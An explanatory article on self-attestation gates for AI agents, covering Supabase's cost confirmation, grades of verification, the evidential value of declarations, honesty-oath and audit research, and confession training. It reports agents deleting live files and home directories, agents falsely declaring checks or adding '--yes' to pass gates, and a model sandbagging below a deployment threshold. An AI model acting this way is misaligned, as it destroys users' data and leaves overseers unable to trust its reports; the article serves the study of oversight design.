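# Self-attestation as a gate on irreversible actions by AI agents

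## What a self-attestation gate is and what it can tell you

A self-attestation gate is a software safeguard that lets an AI agent take a risky action once the agent declares that it has made the required checks. An AI agent is a language model that can act by writing tool calls, which are structured requests (such as "create a project in this region") that other software executes. That software, called the harness, records the calls and their results in a transcript. The agent's own account of its work is additional text written by the model, and it may not match the transcript.

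Gates of this kind matter most before irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense in the system where the agent takes them. Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible, but if the service keeps deleted data for thirty days, the deletion can be undone during that time. The preconditions of an irreversible action are the facts that should hold before the agent takes it, for example that a restorable backup exists, that this is the right folder, and that the owner has agreed.

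A self-attestation is the agent's declaration that it has checked a precondition or that the precondition holds. An attestation gate opens when the agent supplies this declaration, without testing whether it is true. A verified-precondition gate opens only when something other than the agent has confirmed that the precondition holds.

### Supabase's cost confirmation

Supabase, a company that hosts databases, runs a server through which agents can manage its customers' projects. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. A new project can cost money, so Supabase put a gate in front of project creation. NewReleases' *github supabase-community/supabase-mcp v0.3.0*, a copy of the release note that introduced the gate, gives the steps:

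1. The model calls a tool named get_cost, which returns the price of a new project, and tells the user the price.
2. The model calls confirm_cost, "which the user must accept", and gets back a confirmation ID.
3. The model passes the ID to create_project. Without an ID, create_project returns an error.

The server accepts the agent's confirmation at step 2 without checking it with the user. In the tool's description, listed in Claude Marketplaces' directory entry *Supabase*, the company instructs the model to "Ask the user to confirm their understanding of the cost". But the model makes the call, which has only three fields: the type of resource, the amount, and whether the charge is hourly or monthly. None of these records the user's answer, so a model would send the same call whether the user said yes, said no, or was never asked.

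Some client programs (the applications in which a person talks to the agent) pause before each tool call and show it to the user. Supabase presumably means this when it writes that the user must accept. The user then gets a say, but the client provides it, and a user who has switched the prompts off has lost it. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway for filtering tool calls, recommends in *confirm_cost* that this call be held until a human approves it, which would add the missing human check.

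The server does check some things. A contributor on GitHub, proposing an addition to a guide for agents that use Supabase, explained that each confirmation ID is tied to the price when it was issued. If the price changes before the agent creates the project, create_project rejects the old ID. The server also enforces a cap of two active projects on the free tier, regardless of the agent's own count. It relies on the agent only to confirm that a human agreed to pay.

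Newer versions do not appear to have fixed this. NewReleases' *github supabase/mcp mcp-server-supabase-v0.8.0* (2026) records that the developers removed a mention of cost confirmation from the server's general instructions in version 0.8.0, but the tool stayed. Supabase still lists confirm_cost as required for a new project or branch, and the directory entry, which gives its last update as November 2026, shows the same three fields. None of the titles in Supabase's *Pull requests*, the list of proposed code changes open in early June 2026, mentions asking the user to confirm the cost. The server could still ask the user during the call, since a list of fields would not necessarily show this, but none of the published descriptions mentions it.

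The protocol supports this through elicitation, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines as a standard way for a server to request information from the user through the client. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes the steps. The server sends a request to the client, which shows the user which server sent it and why. The user submits an answer, declines or cancels, and the client sends the result back. The model need not write any part of the answer. The answer still passes through code that the client's developer wrote, so the server relies on that developer instead of the model, which is usually safer.

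Not every client supports elicitation, and designers disagree about what to do then. Okta (2026), which makes software for managing user accounts, uses elicitation before its server deletes an application or deactivates a user. If the client cannot show the question, the server returns a message "for the LLM to handle confirmation". On those clients, the verified gate becomes an attestation gate again, and no one else checks the action. The django-stateless-mcp guide *elicitation forms and confirmations* sets a stricter rule that the deletion should never happen if the client cannot put the question to a human.

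Oddly, Supabase's gate covers spending but not deleting or resetting a branch. In the same directory entry, delete_branch needs only the branch's ID, and reset_branch takes no confirmation ID even though its description warns that untracked data "will be lost".

### Five grades of gate

Gates differ in how much they require of the agent and how much of that they test. If the action is deleting a database, for example, the precondition might be that a restorable backup exists.

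| Grade | What the agent supplies | What the gate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | "backup checked: yes" | That the flag is present |
| Written reason | A sentence on why the deletion is safe | That the text is present |
| Cited evidence | The ID of a particular backup | That an ID is present |
| Cited evidence that the gate checks | The ID of a particular backup | That this backup exists, is recent and belongs to this database |
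| A condition the gate reads for itself | Nothing beyond the request to delete | The backup service's own records for this database |

Bare flags are common. A community-built server for Supabase has a tool that runs a high-risk operation the server had first refused. According to Glama's *confirm_destructive_operation*, the agent should explain the risks to the user, get approval, and then use the tool. In the code Glama publishes, the tool passes along an argument named user_confirmation, which the agent fills in. Supabase's own command-line program gained a flag of this kind in November 2026. According to Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes*, version 3 asks for confirmation before every change to a hosted project, with No as the default, and where it cannot ask, the command fails unless it includes the flag "--yes". This protects well against a person typing a command into the wrong window,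 but an agent that writes its own commands can add the flag itself.

A written reason takes the agent more work than a flag and leaves something for a human to read later. But it is little better as evidence that the agent checked anything, since a model can write a plausible sentence about a backup whether or not it looked for one. Cited evidence, such as an ID, is better because someone can look it up and find out if it is false. For example, Prisma, a maker of database tools, requires an agent to quote the user's words of consent before a destructive reset. But until someone checks the evidence, an invented ID passes the gate as easily as a real one.

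The gate runs a test at both the fourth and fifth grades, but the agent chooses the evidence at the fourth and the gate chooses it at the fifth. If the agent cites a backup and the gate confirms only that this backup exists, a real backup of some other database will pass, even though it doesn't establish the precondition. At the fifth grade, the gate starts from the database that is about to be deleted and looks up its backups, so the agent cannot cite the wrong one. The first three grades are attestation gates, and the fifth is a verified-precondition gate. The fourth counts as verified only if what the gate checks is enough to establish the precondition.

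A single action can involve several grades of checking. When an agent creates a Supabase project, the server reads the project cap and checks the cited confirmation ID against the current price, but it takes the call itself as proof that the user agreed. It would be a mistake to call the whole arrangement "verified", because the server never checks the user's agreement independently.

### How a declaration comes to be false

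A false attestation is a declaration that does not match the agent's actions or the facts. It can result from deceit, carelessness or honest error. The gate receives only the declaration, which is the same in each case.

The simplest source of a false attestation is a skipped check, where the agent declares a check it never made, perhaps because the form called for one. Agents also skip checks when no form is involved. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that the agent responsible for deleting the company PocketOS's production database wrote afterwards that it had guessed instead of verifying. A skipped check is also the easiest kind of falsehood to catch afterwards, because the transcript contains no tool call that could have been the check.

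The agent may also do the check badly. For example, it lists the backup folder, finds a file with yesterday's date, and declares that a restorable backup exists, but the file is empty. The transcript does contain a check, so a reviewer has to know what a good one looks like to see the fault. Checking can even cause the damage itself. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss of the directory to a collision between variables.

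The third source is sincere error, in which the agent acts on wrong information. "Sincere" here means only that the declaration agrees with that information.

A case from September 2026 shows how this can happen. The account comes from a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports it as an allegation. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest version. The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. The developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment that the developer called the mirror, which meant clearing out the old one.

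The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent took them for ordinary folders and followed them out of the mirror. According to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the files were deleted by a cleanup script that the agent had written for the job. The script deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. In 103 seconds, it deleted the other 48,218, which were live, along with the file contents stored in the local repository of Git, the version-control program that might otherwise have restored them. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something.

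So the agent believed it was deleting a disposable test copy. If a gate had asked it to declare "I am deleting only files inside the mirror", it would very probably have done so, and nothing in its reasoning would have contradicted the declaration. The published accounts do not report that it looked for junctions first, so the case could strictly be classed as bad checking or no checking. Even then, the gate would have helped little, because an agent that does not suspect that a folder is a pointer has no reason to hesitate before making the declaration. A program that resolved every path to its real location before deleting anything would have found the live files without needing to know what the agent believed.

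Other deletions follow the same pattern. Docker's *coding agent horror stories* recounts how Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named "~" and later tried to remove it. On Unix-like systems, an unquoted "~" means the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware), the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup.

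### How much a declaration is worth

A declaration is evidence, and probability theory has a standard measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. The likelihood ratio of a declaration is how much more often the agent makes it when the check was done than when it was not:

likelihood ratio = P(declared, given check done) ÷ P(declared, given check skipped)

To use it, express the starting confidence as odds and multiply:

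odds after the declaration = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an agent does the required check 90% of the time. It declares that it did the check in 99% of the cases where it did, and in 80% of the cases where it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24, so a declaration raises the odds that the check was done from 9:1 to about 11.1:1, or from 90% to about 92% confidence.

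Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 deletions, checking the precondition before 900 and skipping the check before 100. The gate receives 891 true declarations that the agent checked and 80 false ones, and opens for all 971. It stops the other 20 unchecked deletions, along with 9 that the agent had checked but failed to declare. If the precondition held in those 9, each is a false block, meaning the gate refused an action it should have allowed.

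Suppose a test replaces the declaration, and it passes 99% of the deletions where the check was done and 2% of those where it was skipped. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.02 = 49.5, which raises the odds that the check was done to about 446 to 1, or 99.8% confidence. The gate opens 893 times, and 2 of those are unchecked deletions, down from 80 with the declaration. It still wrongly blocks 9 deletions where the check was done.

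Almost all of the difference comes from the denominator, which is how often the agent declares that it did the check when it actually skipped it. Raising the rate of honest declarations from 99% to 100% would change the result very little. For a declaration to raise the probability that this agent did the check from 90% to 99%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 11, so the agent could declare falsely in no more than 9% of the cases where it skipped the check. To reach 99.9%, the limit is about 0.9%. If the agent could delete the only copy of a company's records, even 99% may be too low, since one in a hundred of the deletions allowed through would be unchecked.

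An absent declaration can therefore be more informative than a present one. In the example, the agent stays silent 29 times and had skipped the check in 20 of them, so silence lowers your confidence that it checked from 90% to about 31%. An attestation gate is most useful when the agent admits it has not checked, but the gate discourages that admission. It returns an error when the field is left empty, often naming the field, and an agent bent on finishing the task fills it in and tries again. As the share of skipped checks that the agent declares as done rises from 80% towards 100%, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the declaration becomes uninformative.

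A likelihood ratio of this kind, however high, also concerns only whether the agent did the check. The precondition may still not hold. Suppose an agent never declares a check that it skipped, but one check in fifty gives the wrong answer. A declaration then makes it certain that the check took place but leaves a 2% chance that the backup is no good. The developer with the 614 junctions could have lost the same files even if the agent had been perfectly truthful.

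### Three views of the gate

Each of the three main views about self-attestation is a bet on a different number in that example.

- Declaring makes the agent check. On this view the declaration is a forcing function, a step that makes someone stop and attend before going on, and its value lies in raising the 90%, however little the finished declaration proves.
- Declarations work when someone audits them and penalises the false ones, because the prospect of being caught pushes the 80% down.
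- Only checked facts should open the gate, so the designer should stop relying on the declaration and build the test with the 2%.

The first view differs from the other two on whether requiring a declaration changes what an agent does or only adds a line to what it writes. People sometimes catch their own omissions when they pause to fill in a form, and a language model might do the same, since the text it has just written affects what it does next. Or it might write "backup verified" whether or not it has checked the backup.

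The second and third views differ partly over penalties. An audit after the fact does not restore a deleted database, so it helps only if it makes the next declaration more honest, and it is not obvious what would penalize a model that starts its next task with no memory of this one. But proponents of the third view have to specify which preconditions a program can check. Software can look up whether a backup exists, but it is much harder for it to establish that a user understood a price. Even where software can run a test, someone still has to show that the test does not rely on information the agent supplied.

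## The case that declaring a check makes the agent carry it out

Supporters of this view care mostly about how filling in the form affects the agent. A field about backups may prompt an agent that is about to delete a database to make a check it would otherwise have skipped. If the agent then looks for a backup, finds none and stops, the gate has saved the data even if nobody reads the form.

Besides reminding a forgetful agent to do the check, a form could influence an agent that is reluctant to lie. If the agent won't write something false, and the gate stays shut when it admits skipping the check, it has to do the check or abandon the task.

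Even a modest effect would help. In the invented example above, the agent skipped the check before 100 deletions, and 80 of those got through the attestation gate. If the form prompted the agent to check in half of those 100 cases, only 40 unchecked deletions would get through, even if it lied at the same rate about the rest. To match the test, which let 2 through, the form would have to prompt a check in 97 or 98 of the 100.

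### Forcing functions

The idea that a form can make someone check comes partly from the design of physical devices. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) describes a forcing function as a constraint under which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening". Whether or not the user is paying attention, a car won't start without its key, and a microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door.

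In *The Checklist Manifesto*, the surgeon Atul Gawande (2009) uses the term more loosely, for simple measures that "force the necessary behavior", including checklists. One of his cases is close to a software gate. In 2005, Columbus Children's Hospital found that more than a third of its appendectomy patients had not received the right antibiotic at the right time. The director of surgical administration put a short checklist on a whiteboard in each operating room and had nurses lay a small metal tent over the scalpel. Before removing it, the nurse confirmed aloud with the team that they had the right patient and the right side of the body, and that the patient had received antibiotics or didn't need them. After three months, 89% of appendicitis patients got the right antibiotic on time, and after ten months all of them did.

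This was one hospital, Gawande mentions no comparison group, and the director had also lectured the staff. The tent also had an advantage that an attestation gate lacks, because the nurse controlled it rather than the surgeon who wanted to start cutting. The nurse also spoke in front of colleagues who could object.

By Norman's definition, an attestation gate is a forcing function only for the declaration, which the agent must write before it can go on, whether or not it has done the check. Norman is also sceptical of the "are you sure?" prompts that computers show before a deletion. People who have just asked for a deletion are usually certain they want it, and they think more about the action than about the file.

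Norman finds that such prompts work well against slips, where a person does something unintended, but poorly against mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. If he means to type a capital W and hits the shortcut for closing the window, the unexpected prompt alerts him. But if he means to close a window and the wrong one is active, he expects the prompt and dismisses it unread. The agent that deleted live files through the junctions was in much the same position as Norman closing the wrong window.

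People also defeat forcing functions that annoy them. Norman describes operators who tied down the "dead man's switch", a control that stops a machine when its operator lets go. An agent can likewise defeat a gate by writing whatever value opens it.

A language model may be less likely than a person to dismiss a prompt unread, because the form's text is always part of the model's input and the model usually starts a task with no memory of earlier forms. But training could produce the same habit. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, and writing "true" in a required field tends to help it finish them, the model may learn to write "true" whether or not it has done the check.

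### Honesty oaths

Psychologists have tested whether a declaration makes people more reluctant to lie. In an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had more than 21,000 people in the UK and the US play a tax game. As Young (2025) describes in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, players earned money from online tasks and paid 35% tax on the earnings they reported, with no penalty for under-reporting. Some took one of 21 oaths, and a control group took none.

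About a quarter of the players under-reported. Ten of the oaths made people more honest, and the other eleven had no effect. Lying cost 21% of the tax due in the control group, and the most effective oath cut that loss to 11.6%.

The wording of the oath made a large difference. In the most effective oath, players declared that they would honestly report their final income from that task. Oaths that presented honesty as all or nothing also worked, as did those that named a specific harm from lying, such as less money for the Red Cross. General statements such as "I am an honest person" and appeals to guilt had no effect. The researchers think that specific wording made it harder for players to rationalize lying.

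Typing out the most effective oath worked better than ticking a box, but this was not true of most of the other oaths. Oaths also worked slightly better when people took them immediately before the report. If agents respond as people do, a designer should prefer a specific written statement, made right before the action, to a flag named "confirmed".

Other experiments give smaller effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven preregistered studies with 7,566 participants. Taking an oath lowered the odds of dishonesty by about 21%. When participants also had a commitment to a partner, for example because they split their winnings, the reduction was only about 5%, and the data were consistent with no effect. An agent at a gate has a user waiting for it to finish, and this might weaken a declaration in a similar way, though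 that is speculative.

Zickfeld and colleagues also note that studies outside the laboratory have found mixed support or none for the idea. One of these, *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, tested something very like an attestation gate. Some users of Guatemala's tax website had to sign a promise of honesty before they could open the tax form. The study found no effect, but the form already ended with a signature box, so the study measured only the effect of an additional declaration.

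Most of these experiments measured lying, but this view of the gate depends on whether people do the work. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* measured both. Online workers had to flip a coin repeatedly and report the number of heads, and the researchers identified those who had skipped the flips by how long they took. The oath reduced the most blatant lies but not skipping. Workers who skipped the flips could still report a believable number, so the oath did not make doing the work their only comfortable option. Still, the result suggests that a declaration may do more to lower the rate of false declarations (80% in the invented example) than to raise the rate of checks (90%).

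The timing also differs, because an oath is a promise about a report the person has yet to make, while an agent at a gate usually declares that it has already made a check. The declaration may come too late to affect whether the agent checked, unless the agent knew in advance that it would have to declare it.

### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known claim in this field was that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. Shu, Mazar and colleagues made it in 2012 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a laboratory experiment with 101 people, they reported that moving the signature from the bottom of a form to the top cut the share who exaggerated their puzzle scores from 79% to 37%. They also reported that, in a field experiment with 13,488 car-insurance customers, those who signed at the top declared about 10% more miles than those who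 signed at the bottom. Governments around the world tried to apply the finding.

The finding did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 participants, none of which found an effect. One was a direct replication of the laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original number. All five original authors were on the team. The paper also reports that the two groups of insurance customers had odometer readings that differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began.

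The team posted the insurance data online, where others could examine them. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, published very strong evidence that someone had fabricated them. The recorded distances were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none higher, as a random number generator would produce. Thousands of customers had also supposedly written down their odometer readings without rounding. The journal retracted the paper that year. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023), a later post on the blog, presented evidence that someone had tampered with the laboratory data as well.

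The retraction removes one of the largest effects anyone had reported for a simple declaration, and most of the remaining effects are much smaller. It does not refute the case for honesty oaths, because Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for a signature and make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing.

### What a model's own text does to its next action

A separate argument applies to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including text the model wrote itself. Without a declaration, the model takes action a with probability P(a | x), where x is the conversation so far. Once it has written a declaration d, the probability is P(a | x, d), which may be different.

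Whether declaring a check leads the agent to carry it out depends partly on where the declaration goes. If it is a field in the delete call, the model has already begun that call when it reaches the field. The harness runs nothing until the call is complete, so the model can't stop halfway to look for a backup and can only write that it checked or that it didn't. The field can still prompt a check before the call, if the model has read the tool's description and plans ahead, or after the gate rejects it, if the model looks before trying again. A separate declaration before the delete call leaves more room for a check.

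A false declaration could also make matters worse. Once "backup verified" is in the conversation, the model may treat it as settled.

Anthropic has tested whether writing alone can improve an agent's actions. Its "think" tool, introduced in March 2025, gives the model a single field for writing a thought. According to the definition reproduced in Willison (2025), *The "think" tool*, the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database" and only adds the thought to a log. The Decoder reports that on simulated airline customer-service tasks, Claude scored 54% higher than its baseline when it had the tool and a prompt optimised for it. On software-engineering tasks, the gain was only 1.6%.

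So a step that retrieves no information can still change what an agent does, at least where the agent has to follow detailed rules. Anthropic recommends the tool for such settings, and for long sequences of decisions in which mistakes have serious consequences. But the airline result came from combining the tool with a better prompt, and it measured task success rather than the number of checks. The model could also write whatever helped it, whereas a declaration requires it to affirm something.

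The benefit may be smaller for newer models. A December 2025 update to Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved. Extended thinking lets the model reason before it answers, without a special tool. A model that already reasons at length before deleting something probably gains less from a required statement about backups.

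OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, used training instead. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how they trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. In OpenAI's o3 model, the average rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the fall may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, which the researchers found reduced covert actions by itself. It is also unclear how much a form would achieve with a model that had no such training.

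Neither project measured whether agents check more often when they have to declare a check. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same deletion tasks with no form, with a true/false flag, and with a field that requires specific details. They could then count in the transcripts how often a relevant lookup came before the delete call.

### Asking for something the agent has to look up

The argument is strongest when the agent can't fill in the form from what it already knows. An agent can write "correct database: true" without looking at anything. Suppose the gate instead requires the host name of the database server and the row count of the table the agent is about to delete. An agent that believes it is working on a small test database probably doesn't know the row count, and the obvious way to get it is to run a query. If the query returns a count of four million from a server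 named "production", the agent has evidence that its belief was wrong.

Asking the agent for the host name and row count also addresses Norman's complaint about confirmation prompts. He recommends displaying the object of an action prominently alongside the action, and the request directs the agent's attention to that object.

The details an attestation requires have to be ones the agent doesn't already have. If it read a host name in an outdated configuration file an hour ago, it may copy that name instead of checking. The details also have to reveal the error the designer is worried about. A row count can reveal that the agent is connected to the wrong database, but it doesn't show whether a backup exists.

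The deletion through the junctions shows how much the result of a check can depend on how the agent carries it out. Suppose a gate had required the agent to report how many files the cleanup script would delete. If the agent's count had followed the junctions, as the script did, it would have found about 55,550 files, more than seven times the number the developer wanted gone, and might well have stopped. A count that did not follow them would have returned about 7,300, and the agent would have gone ahead with more confidence than before.

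The agent can make the number up, just as it can make up a backup ID. A gate with access to the database could count the rows itself, but the count wouldn't show how many the agent expected. The agent could declare the number it expects before it looks, and the gate could then count the rows and refuse the deletion if the real number is far off. An agent that expects 200 rows would find out that the deletion covers four million more before any are deleted, even if it hadn't checked.

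## The case for declarations backed by audits and penalties

Economists and many regulators care more about the consequences of signing a false statement than about how it feels to sign one. Tax offices rely on people to declare their own income, and these declarations are informative partly because the office audits some returns and fines people for false ones. On this view, an AI agent's declaration can also be informative if an auditor is likely to catch a false one and the penalty outweighs the gain from lying.

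### When lying stops paying

Suppose a check costs the signer g in time or money. A signer who skips the check and declares it anyway saves g, but an auditor catches the lie with probability p, and the signer then loses L. Lying therefore costs p × L on average. A signer who cares only about cost will do the check and declare truthfully only if

pL > g

In a simple example, a check costs $50 and the penalty for falsely declaring it done is $2,000. If auditors examine 1% of declarations, lying costs $20 on average and saves $50, so the signer lies. If they examine 5%, lying costs $100 on average, so the signer does the check. The break-even audit rate is g ÷ L, which here is $50 ÷ $2,000, or 2.5%.

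These figures assume that every audit of a false declaration exposes it. If auditors examine 5% of declarations but recognise only half of the false ones they examine, p falls to 2.5% and the signer has no financial reason to be honest. Auditors find it harder to recognise a badly done check than a skipped one.

A lie can also save the signer much more than the cost of the check. If the backup service is down, the agent can't do the check, and its only honest option is to leave the task unfinished. If finishing is worth $500 to the signer, auditors would have to catch more than 25% of lies to deter this one. A penalty that usually deters lying may therefore be too small when the check is impossible or its result rules out the action.

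In the invented example from the first section, the agent skipped the check before 100 of 1,000 deletions and lied about 80 of them. Suppose audits make lying not worth the risk in 72 of those 80 cases, so the agent does the check instead. It now checks before 972 deletions and lies about 8. If it still declares 99% of the checks it does, about 99.2% of its declarations are true, up from 92%. The 8 deletions it lies about still go ahead, compared with 2 unchecked deletions under the test.

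### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that audits can have this effect comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure the pollution. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and it could close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity. But it considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. In terms of the condition, L was large but p was close to zero, as it often is where workers sign for safety rounds they never made. Plants paid about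 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
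- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

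Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. Suspiciously, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges took their own readings, 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and those firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the drop can't be due to better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

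The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants with little to fear from an honest report mostly changed little, and the share of readings within the limit barely moved. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

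The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so they can't say how much the re-checks achieved alone. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but it should not have been enough by itself. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers, and an inaccurate auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees of pay per audit. Auditors may also have feared losing future work, and a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it.

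Higher fees without re-checks would probably have changed little. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

### Self-assessed cybersecurity in US contracting

US defence contractors that handle sensitive information must meet cybersecurity requirements, and for years most of them assessed their own compliance. A contractor entered its score, on a scale from −203 to 110, in a government database.

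One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it hired put the score at −142. The company left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against billing the government on false grounds. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues explain in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025) that MORSECORP's payments had depended partly on its compliance with the cybersecurity rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first such settlement over a defence contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment gave a lower one.

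Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the whistleblower who sued as MORSECORP's head of security. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The whistleblower's share was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. A reward this large can raise p considerably without more official audits, but one settlement doesn't show how many other false scores went unnoticed.

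The defence department is now moving many contractors to outside certification through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. The first of four phases began in November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. The second, scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, adds certification by outside assessors for many contracts that involve sensitive information. The third, due a year later, adds government assessments for the most sensitive work, and the fourth, due in November 2028, extends the requirements to all contracts the programme covers.

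CMMC still relies on declarations. An outside certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. The contractor chooses and pays its assessor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, although CMMC assessors must be accredited and follow conflict-of-interest rules.

Federal agencies used to need a self-attestation from the producer before they could use certain commercial software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The director of the White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it kept agencies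 from developing requirements suited to their own risks and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the attestation form.

Vought gave no figures on how many attestations were false or what they cost. SAFECode, a software industry group, disagrees about the burden. Its executive director, Lipner, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group didn't find the attestation especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that the form covered only some of the recommended practices.

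Vought also complained that the form displaced better checks. An official who has a signed form may not look any further. Similarly, a designer who adds a "backup verified" field to a software gate may feel no need to have the gate look up the backup.

### What an AI agent could lose

A company that signs a false statement can lose money. An agent has none, so L has to come from somewhere else.

One possible penalty is a deduction from the model's reward during training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward, whether or not the model remembers being penalised. Suppose skipping a check and lying about it earns an extra 0.05 points on average, because the model finishes more tasks. If a grader catches one lie in ten and deducts 1 point, the average penalty is 0.1 points. As with a penalty in dollars, the average penalty exceeds the average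 gain, so training should make this kind of lie rarer. But a grader catches some kinds of lie less often than others, and training may leave the model with the kinds the grader misses.

An operator could also withdraw permissions after a false declaration, for instance by removing the agent's access to the delete tool. The threat probably wouldn't deter the agent unless its training had taught it to value its permissions, which developers may not want. Withdrawal would still protect the data from that agent. The operator should probably restrict every copy of the same model doing similar work, since a lie by one copy is evidence about the others.

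The third possibility is to make the operator liable for the agent's false declarations. A company understands what a $4.6 million settlement means, and it can respond by choosing a more honest model, auditing more transcripts or keeping better backups. It might also replace the attestation gate with one that checks whether the precondition holds. Liability could therefore work well even without making declarations more reliable, because it could lead companies to stop depending on them.

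### Paying the model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honest reports directly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession" that the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets an additional reward for admitting it.

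OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that it failed to confess must be higher, unless it broke its instructions every time. It would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half the cases. OpenAI found that most of the failures to confess came from confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake.

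Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessions work because admitting a fault is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. In one experiment, they asked a model for text with a set number of words in each sentence and used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which often fooled the judge. The same judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Even a weak judge can confirm that a sentence has the wrong count once a confession points to it.

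The team's later results are mostly encouraging. After a newer training run, the model was more likely to state plainly that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. It got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which it had read that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that this was to stay under the threshold.

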